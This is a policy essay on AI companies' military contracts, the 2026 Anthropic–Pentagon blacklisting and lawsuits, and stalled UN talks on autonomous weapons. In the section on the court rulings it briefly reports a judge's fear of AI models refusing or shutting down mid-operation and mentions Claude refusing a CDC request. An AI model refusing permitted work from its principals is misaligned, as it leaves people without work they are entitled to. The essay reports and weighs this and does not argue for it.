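The Effective Altruism Forum post *Anthropic teams up with Palantir and AWS to sell AI* objected that Anthropic couldn't guarantee how customers would use Claude on Amazon hardware it didn't control. It also complained that safety, for Anthropic, meant "just that they try to prevent it from doing unintended harm". If a commander uses Claude to find a target and the strike kills the person the commander meant to kill, the model has worked as intended. An alignment researcher might see no failure in a strike that does exactly the harm a disarmament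 campaigner wants to prevent.

In these few dozen comments, many of the arguments on both sides were about catastrophe and enforcement, and far fewer were about the people military AI would be used against. People who enjoy arguing online wrote most of the comments, so they aren't evidence of what most safety researchers thought.

### Campaigners against racing

In February 2024 PauseAI and a smaller group, No AGI, protested outside OpenAI's San Francisco office against its military work and its pursuit of AGI. Holly Elmore, who led PauseAI's American branch, complained that companies could change even sensible rules whenever they liked, as Google soon did.

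Most of the anti-race faction said little about the later contracts. MIRI and ControlAI don't appear to have made prominent statements about the Palantir deal, the Anduril partnership or the July awards. This fits their priorities, because anyone who believes Anthropic is helping to build a machine that could kill everyone is unlikely to see its intelligence contracts as the worst thing it does. One critic of racing made roughly this point in the debate over the Palantir deal.

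Open Philanthropy also seems to have published no view on the contracts. Its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic, which would have made either praise or criticism awkward. But Open Philanthropy rarely comments on individual business deals, so the investment may not explain its silence.

### Company staff

The protests of 2024 were smaller than the 2018 petition against Maven, which thousands of Google employees signed. In May 2024, nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind signed a letter asking the company to end its work for military organisations. Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* (2024) mentioned the letter in its report on OpenAI's partnership with Anduril. After Google dropped its weapons pledge, the *Financial Times* reported that about 300 DeepMind staff in London were trying to join a union, partly because of the company's defence work.

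OpenAI employees questioned the Anduril partnership on internal forums within hours. The Decoder, drawing on messages seen by the *Washington Post*, reports that they asked how OpenAI would stop anyone from using the technology against aircraft with people on board. They had some reason to ask, because the press release mentioned threats from "legacy manned platforms" as well as drones. One employee accused the company of playing down what it meant to work with a weapons maker. When managers talked about helping democracies, some staff replied that the United States also arms authoritarian allies. Other employees supported the deal.

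Sam Altman answered that OpenAI was "proud to help keep safe the people who risk their lives" for the country. Protecting them is a serious reason to build drone defences, but Altman didn't answer the question about crewed aircraft. OpenAI went ahead with the partnership, and he said the following April that the company would "really want to engage in national security areas". None of these protests is known to have led to the cancellation of a contract, unlike the one in 2018.

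### Disarmament and human-rights groups

The first criticism of OpenAI's new policy came from people who study the use of AI in war. Lucy Suchman belongs to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, one of the groups that founded Stop Killer Robots. She told The Intercept that a company would be "disingenuous" to help build military systems while claiming it had nothing to do with weapons. She argued that you can't separate a weapon from the command system that directs it. Sarah Myers West of AI Now pointed out that OpenAI had dropped the words "military and warfare" while Israel was using AI to select targets in Gaza.

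In the same article, Heidy Khlaaf, an engineer who later joined AI Now, warned that language models were too inaccurate and biased for war and would increase civilian casualties. Her warning is partly an argument for better safeguards, and it has weakened as models have improved, whereas Suchman's argument would apply even to a perfect model.

Google's reversal drew a wider response. Human Rights Watch criticised the company for abandoning its self-imposed limits, and Amnesty International called the decision shameful. WILPF cited the reversal as evidence that voluntary rules don't last. Stop Killer Robots concentrated on governments and does not seem to have campaigned prominently against the Anthropic or Anduril deals. The treaty it seeks would bind states and cover autonomous weapons, not chatbots that summarise intelligence.

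The objection to supply became a formal demand only in June 2026, when Amnesty International's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (2026) asked technology firms and governments to stop supplying AI for the "military kill chain". The kill chain is the steps from finding a target to attacking it and checking the result. For other AI systems, the signatories asked suppliers to make sure that their products didn't contribute to violations of international law.

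Privacy International, a London group that campaigns against surveillance, objects to safeguards that protect only Americans. In *What does it mean when Big Tech goes to war?*, it calls the preoccupation with protecting Americans "ridiculous and irresponsible", because surveillance of foreigners could lead to autonomous weapons targeting them. Anthropic's 2024 terms had this gap, since they prohibited domestic surveillance but allowed foreign intelligence analysis.

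### Safeguards or supply?

The two approaches would treat many uses differently. The table applies Anthropic's 2024 rules for selected agencies, the 2026 joint statement and WILPF's position to five examples. Some entries are judgements, because neither Anthropic nor the signatories discussed these exact cases.

| Military use | Anthropic's 2024 rules | Joint statement | WILPF |
|---|---|---|---|
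| Summarising aircraft repair manuals | Allowed | Allowed with safeguards | Opposed |
| Analysing foreign intelligence | Allowed | Opposed if it helps to find targets | Opposed |
| Suggesting targets for an officer to approve | Unclear | Opposed | Opposed |
| Helping soldiers shoot down drones | Probably forbidden | Unclear | Opposed |
| Running an autonomous weapon | Forbidden | Opposed | Opposed |

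The hardest case to classify would be one in which an analyst asks Claude where an enemy commander sleeps and passes the answer to a colleague who plans air strikes. Anthropic could call this intelligence analysis, which its rules allowed, or the use of a weapon, which they prohibited. A rule against weapons restricts little if most of the work of choosing a target counts as intelligence analysis.

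People who asked for safeguards also had to trust companies to keep them. OpenAI removed its general ban without having to consult anyone, and Google deleted a pledge that had lasted nearly seven years. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) again stresses democratic accountability, but OpenAI can revise that document too. A law or a published contract term would be harder to change, and outside inspection would help show whether anyone was obeying it.

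Refusing to supply an army avoids the need to monitor a customer that works in secret, but it works only if enough suppliers refuse. Palantir replaced Google on Maven, and Meta cannot recall a copy of Llama that an army has already downloaded. Campaigners could answer that a company is responsible for what it sells even if a competitor would sell the same thing, and that every refusal makes the work slower, more expensive and less respectable. These arguments are weaker for a system that only stops incoming drones, because the people it protects might die while the army looks for another supplier.

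By the end of 2025, the safeguards approach had not had its main test. Anthropic had turned down some surveillance work, but no company had publicly risked its Pentagon contract to defend a limit on weapons, as Anthropic would two months later.

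## What did the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon reveal?

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon blacklisted it. The dispute showed that an AI company can stick to a limit even when the consequences for it are severe. It also showed that one company's refusal does little to restrain a military, because the Pentagon moved most of its classified work to Anthropic's competitors within about six months. Anthropic's reason for its limit on weapons also differed considerably from the one disarmament campaigners give.

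### From a contract dispute to a blacklist

The dispute began in autumn 2025, during talks about adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for AI tools. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), officials told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic had already loosened its rules for the Pentagon since 2024, and by January 2026 they allowed offensive cyber operations. It agreed to drop most of the remaining restrictions, but not its bans on "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans.

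Starting in December, Dario Amodei exchanged draft contract language with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering. On 9 January, Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk", a label the government normally reserves for foreign suppliers that might spy on or sabotage its systems. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. Amodei pointed out that the first threat implied Claude was a danger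 to national security, while the second implied it was essential.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the supply chain label and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Hours later, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon.

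### What Anthropic objected to

Anthropic's statement of 26 February, issued under Amodei's name, gives different reasons for the two limits. It calls mass domestic surveillance "incompatible with democratic values". Amodei argues that a promise to obey the law isn't enough, because the government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. This objection would be stronger with a more capable model.

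Better models and better oversight could remove Amodei's objection to fully autonomous weapons. He calls partially autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine "vital to the defense of democracy" and says fully autonomous ones "may prove critical for our national defense". He refuses to supply them because today's models are "simply not reliable enough" and because proper oversight and guardrails don't exist yet. Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon make the systems more reliable. It had also reportedly competed for a $100 million Pentagon prize for voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*.

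The contrast between principle and reliability is imperfect. In his emails to the Pentagon, Amodei warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, which is a practical objection to surveillance. His worry about weapons also goes beyond accuracy, since he doubts they would show the judgement of professional soldiers. But he never says that a machine should not decide to kill someone, the central commitment of the 2018 pledge.

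The statement is also written from an American point of view. The limit on surveillance protects only people in the United States, and Anthropic says it will not provide a product that endangers "America's warfighters and civilians". Amodei begins with the need to defeat "our autocratic adversaries", and adds that Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. So he still supported the US lead strategy while defending two exceptions to it.

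Anthropic says it has never objected to a particular military operation. *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails*, by the legal and ethics scholars Dorsey, Schwarz and colleagues, cites reports that US forces used Claude, through Palantir's software, in the January 2026 raid that seized the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. If people made the decisions to use force, the raid would not have broken either of Anthropic's limits, whether or not it was legal.

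### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. OpenAI claims its agreement has more guardrails than Anthropic's did. However, the contract language it published allows use for "all lawful purposes" and bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

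This limit is therefore only as strict as the rules it refers to. The main one, Pentagon Directive 3000.09, doesn't ban autonomous or semi-autonomous weapons. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and an officer who sends drones to hunt for targets inside a marked area might meet that requirement. OpenAI says the contract refers to the rules as they stand today, so a later government couldn't weaken the limit by changing the rules. But Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* says Hegseth's January memo had apparently already removed the requirement for human judgment. The contract cites the 2023 version of the directive, so it isn't clear whether the directive or the memo would prevail.

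OpenAI relies heavily on a promise to deploy its models only in the cloud (in data centres), not on "edge" devices such as the computer inside a drone. It reasons that a fully autonomous weapon would have to carry its model on board, because an enemy could cut the drone's connection. The restriction does stop the Pentagon from installing an OpenAI model in a drone and sending it to fight without a connection.

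Keeping a model in a data centre doesn't stop it from choosing targets and planning an attack in advance. Suppose OpenAI's model studies surveillance footage, picks out 20 vehicles and plans a route to each. Small vision programs on the drones, running on computers as cheap as a Raspberry Pi, then recognise the vehicles and attack. The model would have stayed in the cloud, but no person would have chosen the targets. Drones that stayed connected could also keep consulting the model in flight. Anthropic rejected the distinction between cloud and edge for this kind of reason, according to a report in *The Atlantic* that Transformer quotes.

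OpenAI would also run classifiers, programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers. A classifier might detect a request to choose targets, but it couldn't determine whether an officer had reviewed the list before the strike. A source told The Verge that OpenAI's classifiers wouldn't be allowed to block a use the government considered legal. OpenAI says it keeps full discretion over its safety software, will involve staff with security clearances, and could end the contract if the Pentagon broke it. The published terms don't settle what would happen if the two sides disagreed about the law. Sam Altman reportedly told staff the following week that OpenAI doesn't get to make operational decisions.

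Although OpenAI's rule on weapons is weaker than Anthropic's was, OpenAI has more ways to check compliance and may be better placed to notice a breach. Anthropic's restrictions were purely contractual. It couldn't enforce them technically and had no direct view of how the Pentagon used Claude.

OpenAI improved its surveillance terms within days. An amendment announced on 2 March forbids deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with data the government has bought, which addresses much of Amodei's complaint. The Pentagon also said that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement. The amendment covers only deliberate surveillance, so it leaves room for data that an agency collects by accident. Even so, the Pentagon accepted from OpenAI a limit close to one it had just refused from Anthropic. This may be because OpenAI's version presents the limit as what the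 law already requires, whereas Anthropic openly asked for more than the law requires.

### Two lawsuits, two results

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon was using two different procurement laws against it. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended one designation later that month and struck it down on 27 August. She also blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public. The government's whole justification was a four-page memo, and its lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The Pentagon also kept negotiating with Anthropic after blacklisting it, and told the company that they were "very close".

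The federal appeals court in Washington, however, upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during a military operation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a company does not become a supply chain risk in the legal sense by openly holding its customer to limits, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

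Katsas's fear is reasonable for AI in general but doesn't distinguish Anthropic from its competitors. A contract clause can't switch off a model, and Lin found that the monitoring software on the Pentagon's version of Claude couldn't intervene either. Claude's training could still lead it to refuse a request, as the commercial version did for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. But OpenAI trains its models too, and it also runs its own safety software while the Pentagon uses them, so it seems to have more power than Anthropic to interrupt an operation.

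A better argument for the Pentagon is that an elected government should decide how its army fights. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, objects to a "mission-critical" supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses. Voters can remove a president but not the head of Anthropic. This is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, as Lin agreed it was free to do, but a much weaker reason to forbid every military contractor to do unrelated business with Anthropic.

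Some prominent supporters of a US lead sided with Anthropic. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs from retired senior officers and from a group that included the Institute for Progress and Saif Khan, who had mapped the chip supply chain before the 2022 export controls. Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a brief. Wanting the US to beat China therefore did not require accepting the Pentagon's view of a supplier's obligations to it.

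On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials, including Avril Haines and Jake Sullivan, supported the request. They argued that the ruling threatens every defence contractor because Congress gave this court sole authority over such designations, according to *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* (Vincent, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that a rehearing seemed likely. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. If the ruling stands, the next company that wants to insist on a limit will know that it could lose much more than one contract.

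### How quickly the Pentagon replaced Claude

On 6 March the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Eight days after that period ended on 2 September, Emil Michael told reporters that the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified work to other models, including all the work on Maven, its targeting system, "months ago". *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Maven's users now have models from OpenAI and xAI and that, according to Michael, they prefer the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude.

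Michael had an incentive to say the change was going well, but even allowing for that, the Pentagon took about half a year to replace a supplier it had depended on. Anthropic's refusal caused delay and expense but didn't end any military use of AI. Michael also concluded that the Pentagon should never again rely on a single model, which would give any future company that refuses less leverage than Anthropic had.

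### Proof that a treaty is needed, or a company to praise?

Human Rights Watch called the Pentagon's decision "a clear sign" that it was unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. The group urged governments meeting in Geneva that week for CCW talks to strengthen the draft treaty. The dispute supports the group's case well in one respect, because a change of leadership at the Pentagon was enough to put a long-standing policy on human judgement in doubt, and a treaty would be harder to undo. But it is not evidence that the United States would join one.

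The Future of Life Institute reacted more warmly to the companies. In its *Statement from Max Tegmark on the Department of War’s ultimatum* (2026), Tegmark commended both Anthropic and OpenAI for the principle that AI should never kill people without meaningful human control. Anthropic's own statement contains a weaker principle than this, and OpenAI agreed to "all lawful purposes" the same day. Tegmark's position is much closer to the disarmament groups' position. He wants fully autonomous weapons prohibited in the United States and globally "even if they could be made effective", because they would threaten human dignity, escalate wars and spread to terrorists. He also said that people's safety and rights shouldn't depend on a company's internal policy, and asked lawmakers to write the red lines into law.

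Others asked whether Anthropic's objection was a moral one. Transformer answered that the companies aren't against lethal autonomous weapons and "just think they're not ready yet". That is accurate for weapons but not for domestic surveillance. Someone who mainly fears badly behaved AI could accept an objection about timing, since a weapon might no longer be dangerous in that way once its model is reliable. A campaigner who thinks no machine should choose whom to kill would find the objection unsatisfactory because it might no longer apply at that point.

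On the Effective Altruism Forum, a few commenters on Anthropic's statement argued about the other limit. One, who wasn't American, asked whether Anthropic thought mass surveillance of everyone else was fine. Another replied that critics often ignored the hard trade-offs the company faced, but agreed that nationality makes no moral difference. Dorsey and colleagues had the same doubt and called Anthropic's guardrails "quite minimal". They also noted that the guardrails might allow AI to choose targets for people to approve.

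### The joint statement of June 2026

Four months after the ultimatum, Amnesty International and the digital-rights group Access Now published a statement that goes well beyond Anthropic's limits. Access Now's version, *Joint statement on AI in warfare*, lists 137 organisations, including Stop Killer Robots, WILPF and Article 36, and 165 individuals as signatories. Dozens of these individuals worked at Google, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. The Future of Life Institute, PauseAI and ControlAI did not sign it, and neither did anyone listed as an Anthropic employee.

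The signatories ask companies not to:

- make or carry out contracts with armed forces that commit possible violations of international law;
- supply AI that generates targets, tracks people by their faces or bodies, or otherwise supports attacks on people;
- supply AI, including language models, for other military decisions until there is genuine accountability, oversight and meaningful human control.

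The signatories ask governments to stop using AI in targeting and to disclose how they use it in war. Their request about contracts differs most from Anthropic's approach. Anthropic looks at what a customer does with Claude, whereas the signatories also want companies to consider how the customer behaves in general.

The signatories, citing an NBC investigation, say that Claude and Maven helped support American and Israeli attacks on Iran. The two countries reportedly struck nearly 2,000 targets in the first 48 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. The signatories blame AI for increasing the speed and scale of the American strikes, though they acknowledge that much about its precise role is unclear. The rate alone can't show that officers approved targets carelessly, since they may have chosen many of them long before and large staffs work in parallel. Outsiders would need to know how long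 a person spent on each target to judge that, and the signatories want governments to publish this kind of information.

They also deny that a "human in the loop" can currently fix the problem. Like Acheson, they fear that an officer's approval can become a formality. The argument is persuasive about hurried approval, but the signatories make the broader claim that no technical or procedural fix can currently prevent the harm. They don't consider stricter procedures, such as a minimum time for each review or a daily limit on the targets one officer may approve. Those might help, although an army in a hurry would be tempted to drop them.

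The signatories quote Amodei's remark that frontier models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. Their own demand about language models is also conditional, but it lasts "until" people can exercise real control and answer for what happens, whereas Amodei's main condition is a more reliable model. A model that never made a mistake could meet the reliability condition and still leave an officer approving a target every few seconds.

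### How far a red line resembles a ban

A red line like Anthropic's resembles a ban because it rules out a whole category of use, even one the customer says is legal. Anthropic also kept to its line under pressure, which is what governments promise to do when they sign a treaty. The table compares Anthropic's limit on weapons with OpenAI's contract and the treaty that Stop Killer Robots wants.

| | Anthropic's limit | OpenAI's contract | Proposed treaty |
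|---|---|---|---|
| Who must obey | The Pentagon when it uses Claude | The Pentagon when it uses OpenAI's models | Every state that joins, whoever made the software |
| Weapons covered | Those with no human involvement | Those for which existing rules require human control | Those that target people or lack meaningful human control |
| AI that suggests targets | Not covered | Allowed if lawful | Mostly outside it |
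| Duration | Until Anthropic thinks the models and safeguards are ready | The life of the contract | Indefinite, though states can usually leave |
| Who checks | The Pentagon itself | OpenAI, in part | Not settled |

A company's limits are narrower in scope than a treaty's, mainly because a company can restrict only its own product. Anthropic could keep Claude out of a weapon, but it couldn't stop the Pentagon from using Grok. A treaty would apply to the weapon whichever model it used. It would also protect people of any nationality, unlike Anthropic's limit on surveillance.

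Companies can also loosen their own rules, as OpenAI and Google had already done. Dorsey and colleagues point out that Anthropic released a looser version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its public commitments on catastrophic risks, on 24 February, the day Hegseth delivered his ultimatum. The revision shows that Anthropic's other safety promises could change, although the company didn't give way on weapons two days later. By contrast, a government that leaves a treaty normally has to announce it and wait, and other governments can object in the meantime.

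Contracts and treaties differ less in enforcement than it might seem. Anthropic had to trust the Pentagon because it couldn't see how the military used Claude. Inspectors would also struggle to verify compliance with a treaty that depends on a drone's software. The main remedy for Anthropic or OpenAI is to end the contract, which punishes a breach only if the Pentagon can't easily find another supplier. A treaty could require each member to prosecute its own officials for violations, as the landmine treaty does, and would give other states a legal basis for complaint. Neither remedy was available in February 2026 because the United States wasn't bound by such a treaty.

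## Does the US–China race framing undercut a ban on autonomous weapons?

Talk of an AI race with China probably makes a ban on autonomous weapons harder to achieve, but it was not the main obstacle in 2026. The United States was already resisting a treaty before such talk became common in Washington. Russia, whose reasons have little to do with China, did the most to keep treaty negotiations from starting that November.

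Race talk could hurt the prospects of a ban in four ways:

- It could make restraint look like defeat. In a contest that one side must win, a government that gives up a weapon seems to be helping its rival.
- It could raise military budgets. An army that has bought thousands of autonomous drones has more to lose from a ban, and so do the companies that make them.
- It could lower trust. People who keep hearing that China will do anything to win will doubt that it would keep a promise to hold back.
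- It could draw attention from weapons to AGI, so that officials neglect the cheaper machines armies already use.

### What officials have said

Pete Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 comes closest to treating restraint as defeat. It tells the armed forces that speed will win the military AI race, and that moving too slowly is a bigger risk than using imperfectly aligned AI. By that reasoning, requiring an officer to review every target would be a handicap. But the strategy is about the Pentagon's own habits rather than the talks in Geneva.

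Spending on autonomy clearly responds to China. In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defence, announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. She said it would help overcome China's advantage in "mass", meaning its larger numbers of ships, missiles and people. Two years later, under a president of the other party, the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomy. These programmes give officers and contractors a stake in the technology, but they can't explain why the United States opposed a treaty before the programmes existed.

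The best evidence about trust comes from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which did much to make AI a contest with China. Its 2021 final report rejected a global ban on autonomous weapons, partly because it expected any commitments from Russia or China to be "empty". Its other objections included the difficulty of defining the weapons and checking compliance, and it thought that properly tested ones could be lawful, so it might well have opposed a ban even if it had trusted China.

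There is little sign that AGI has distracted governments from the treaty. *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), from Automated Decision Research, the monitoring arm of Stop Killer Robots, found that 46 states were ready at the end of 2025 to negotiate from the text drafted in Geneva. By September 2026, 76 were ready, even though fear of superintelligence had grown. AI safety donors do spend most of their money on AGI risk, but mainly because they fear extinction.

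The reluctant governments in Geneva argue mostly about law and procedure. Jurist reports that at the November 2026 conference, the United States preferred voluntary norms and Russia said that existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons. Neither government mentioned a race in these arguments. This is weak evidence about motives, because a diplomat who worries about China may still find a legal argument more presentable.

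Supporters of a treaty also talk about arms races. The 2025 General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons lists "the risk of an emerging arms race" among its concerns, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The Arms Control Association's *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions* reports that in 2024 the campaign pointed to American and Russian weapons programmes as a sign that countries were looking to compete for military advantage. Warning that everyone could lose a race is an argument for a treaty, but saying that one's own country has to win it undercuts that argument.

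### How distrust could sink a ban that both sides want

A simple game shows how much trust a ban might need. Suppose the United States and China each decide whether to give up autonomous weapons, with these invented payoffs (the American one first):

| | China restrains | China arms |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **US arms** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both countries prefer mutual restraint to any other outcome. Let *p* be the probability the United States assigns to China restraining itself. For the United States, restraint is worth 4*p* and arming is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is at least as good as arming when 4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, which means *p* is at least two-thirds.

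If American officials put the chance that China will comply at 80%, restraint is worth 3.2 and arming 2.8, so they accept the ban. If a year of speeches about Chinese cheating lowers their estimate to 60%, restraint is worth 2.4 and arming 2.6, so they arm. If Chinese officials reason the same way, both countries end up with 2 when they could have had 4. The weapons are no more useful than before, and each government would still prefer the ban if it could rely on the other to comply.

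The result changes if arming alone is worth 5. Arming is then worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*, which is more than the 4*p* from restraint however high *p* is. Even a government certain that its rival would restrain itself would arm, because 5 is more than 4. In this case, talk that lowers trust does no damage to a ban, because there would have been no ban anyway.

Race talk could also change the payoffs. If leaders start to value beating China for its own sake, arming alone becomes more attractive. If arming alone has a payoff of *x*, where *x* is no more than 4, restraint requires *p* to be at least 2/(6 − *x*). The table changes one payoff at a time.

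| Payoffs | Trust needed for restraint |
|---|---|
| As above | 67% |
| Arming alone pays 3.5 | 80% |
| Arming alone pays 5 | No amount is enough |
| Both arming pays 1 each | 50% |
| Restraining alone pays 1 | 50% |

The last two rows suggest that concern about accidental war and better defences might both help. When campaigners convince governments that two automated forces could start a war by accident, mutual arming looks worse and a ban needs less trust. A country with good jammers and anti-drone guns loses less if its rival cheats, so some military spending could make a ban easier to accept.

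Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. The game also includes only the United States and China, while any one of 128 countries can block an agreement at the Geneva talks.

### Who opposed a treaty, and since when?

The Pentagon's first directive on autonomous weapons, in 2012, regulated them but did not prohibit them. When the CCW began discussing them in 2014, American diplomats already considered a ban premature. By August 2018 the United States, Russia, Israel, South Korea and Australia all opposed treaty negotiations. India also thought a binding treaty premature. China had endorsed a ban on use that April, but defined the weapons so narrowly that the ban would cover almost nothing. In January 2024 Human Rights Watch (2024) complained that a handful of major military powers had repeatedly used the consensus rule to block treaty talks.

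The idea of an AI race with China spread in Washington from about 2017. That was too late to create American opposition to a treaty banning autonomous weapons, though it may have hardened it. The military rivalry is older, and the Pentagon was already seeking an edge over China and Russia through autonomy in its Third Offset Strategy of 2014. If that rivalry produced both the race framing and the opposition to a treaty, toning down the framing would do little to advance a treaty.

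The US–China race does little to explain why the other opponents resist a ban. Israel wants advanced weapons for use against enemies close to home, South Korea faces North Korea across a land border, and India has fought wars with both Pakistan and China. These threats would make each country cautious about giving up a weapon even without American speeches about AGI.

### American votes at the United Nations

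The General Assembly has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, votes about a month before the full Assembly. The table gives votes for, votes against and abstentions.

| Year | First Committee | Full Assembly | US vote | US president |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | Yes | Biden |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | Yes | Biden |
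| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | No | Trump |

Talk of a race with China was prominent in all three years. The Biden administration restricted chip sales to China in 2022 and launched Replicator in 2023, but still voted yes. The US vote changed after a new administration took office.

The resolutions also became more demanding, which complicates the comparison. The 2023 text mainly requested a report from the Secretary-General. The 2024 text created a new UN forum for talks, as Human Rights Watch noted, and the 2025 text called on the CCW to finish its draft with a view to future negotiations. A Democratic administration might also have objected to the 2025 text.

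A separate resolution on military AI in general is a better test because its content changed less. The United States voted for it in 2024 but against a similar text in 2025, alongside Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The American delegation said the resolution risked "starting down the unwelcome and unhelpful path" of global governance. This objection was about the UN, not China. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had made much the same objection about AI generally to the Security Council in September 2025.

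The administration's dislike of UN agreements extends to weapons without AI. On 29 October 2026 the United States cast the only vote against a resolution on the illegal trade in small arms, while 178 states supported it. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *小型武器の非合法取引決議案、国連第一委で採択* (2026) that the same resolution had passed without a vote every year from 2022 to 2025. Nobody thinks the United States is racing China for illegal small arms, so the race framing probably doesn't explain this vote.

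So the change of government explains the votes better than talk of a race with China does. The two are hard to separate completely, because Trump's officials often justify their hostility to AI regulation by saying that America has to win. Biden's yes votes also did not amount to support for a treaty, since his administration promoted a voluntary declaration on military AI and resisted binding rules in Geneva.

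Other governments have not followed the United States. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports that the First Committee's latest resolution got 163 votes in favor at the end of October 2026, seven more than at the same stage in 2025. The total doesn't show how the United States voted, but a return to yes would have been surprising after what its diplomats did in Geneva the month before.

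### Russia's reasons

Russia voted against the resolution in 2023, 2024 and 2025, regardless of who was US president. It has a much more immediate reason to object than competition over AGI. It is fighting a war in which both armies use AI-assisted drones, so a ban on drones that hunt people might take away a weapon it wants this year. According to Jurist, Russia argued in a 2024 working paper that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns with states' defence interests.

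Russia and the United States have still worked for similar changes. On the last day of expert talks in September 2026, their diplomats pushed through the removal of several safeguards from the draft text, including a requirement for people to review AI-selected targets, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which relays a *Washington Post* investigation. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), adds that the text also lost its requirements that the weapons be predictable and reliable. Each country brought about ten lawyers to a closed meeting, and the edits came too fast for small delegations to follow.

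The same article quotes the East Asia Institute, a South Korean think tank, which attributes the cooperation to the Trump administration's scepticism of international oversight of AI and Russia's distrust of Western-led rules. This explanation is more convincing than a shared fear of China, because Russia is China's partner.

The American position in September also matched a change at home. Several of the deleted safeguards resembled provisions in the Pentagon's 2023 directive. Trump had ordered the Pentagon in June 2026 to update that directive within 90 days, and no new version had appeared by late September. While the US government was reconsidering its own rules, it had an obvious reason to keep similar ones out of an international text.

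### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's parties met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November to decide what to do next, since the expert group's mandate was about to expire. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) wanted to negotiate a binding treaty within a year. Early in the week, a clear majority supported a more cautious proposal for a binding protocol by 2028, according to Løvold, who writes for the advocacy group Lex International.

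Russia held up the agenda on the first day. By Thursday evening, someone had proposed an alternative to nearly every important word in the text. The proposed changes included replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate" and having the protocol only "clarify" or "codify" existing law. On Friday, the chair's screen showed the term "framework protocol", which few delegates seemed to understand. Russia's head of delegation reportedly said the delegation had no instructions from Moscow allowing negotiations of any kind.

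The majority kept making concessions through the night. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday the text read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", and no longer promised a binding treaty. Russia still objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

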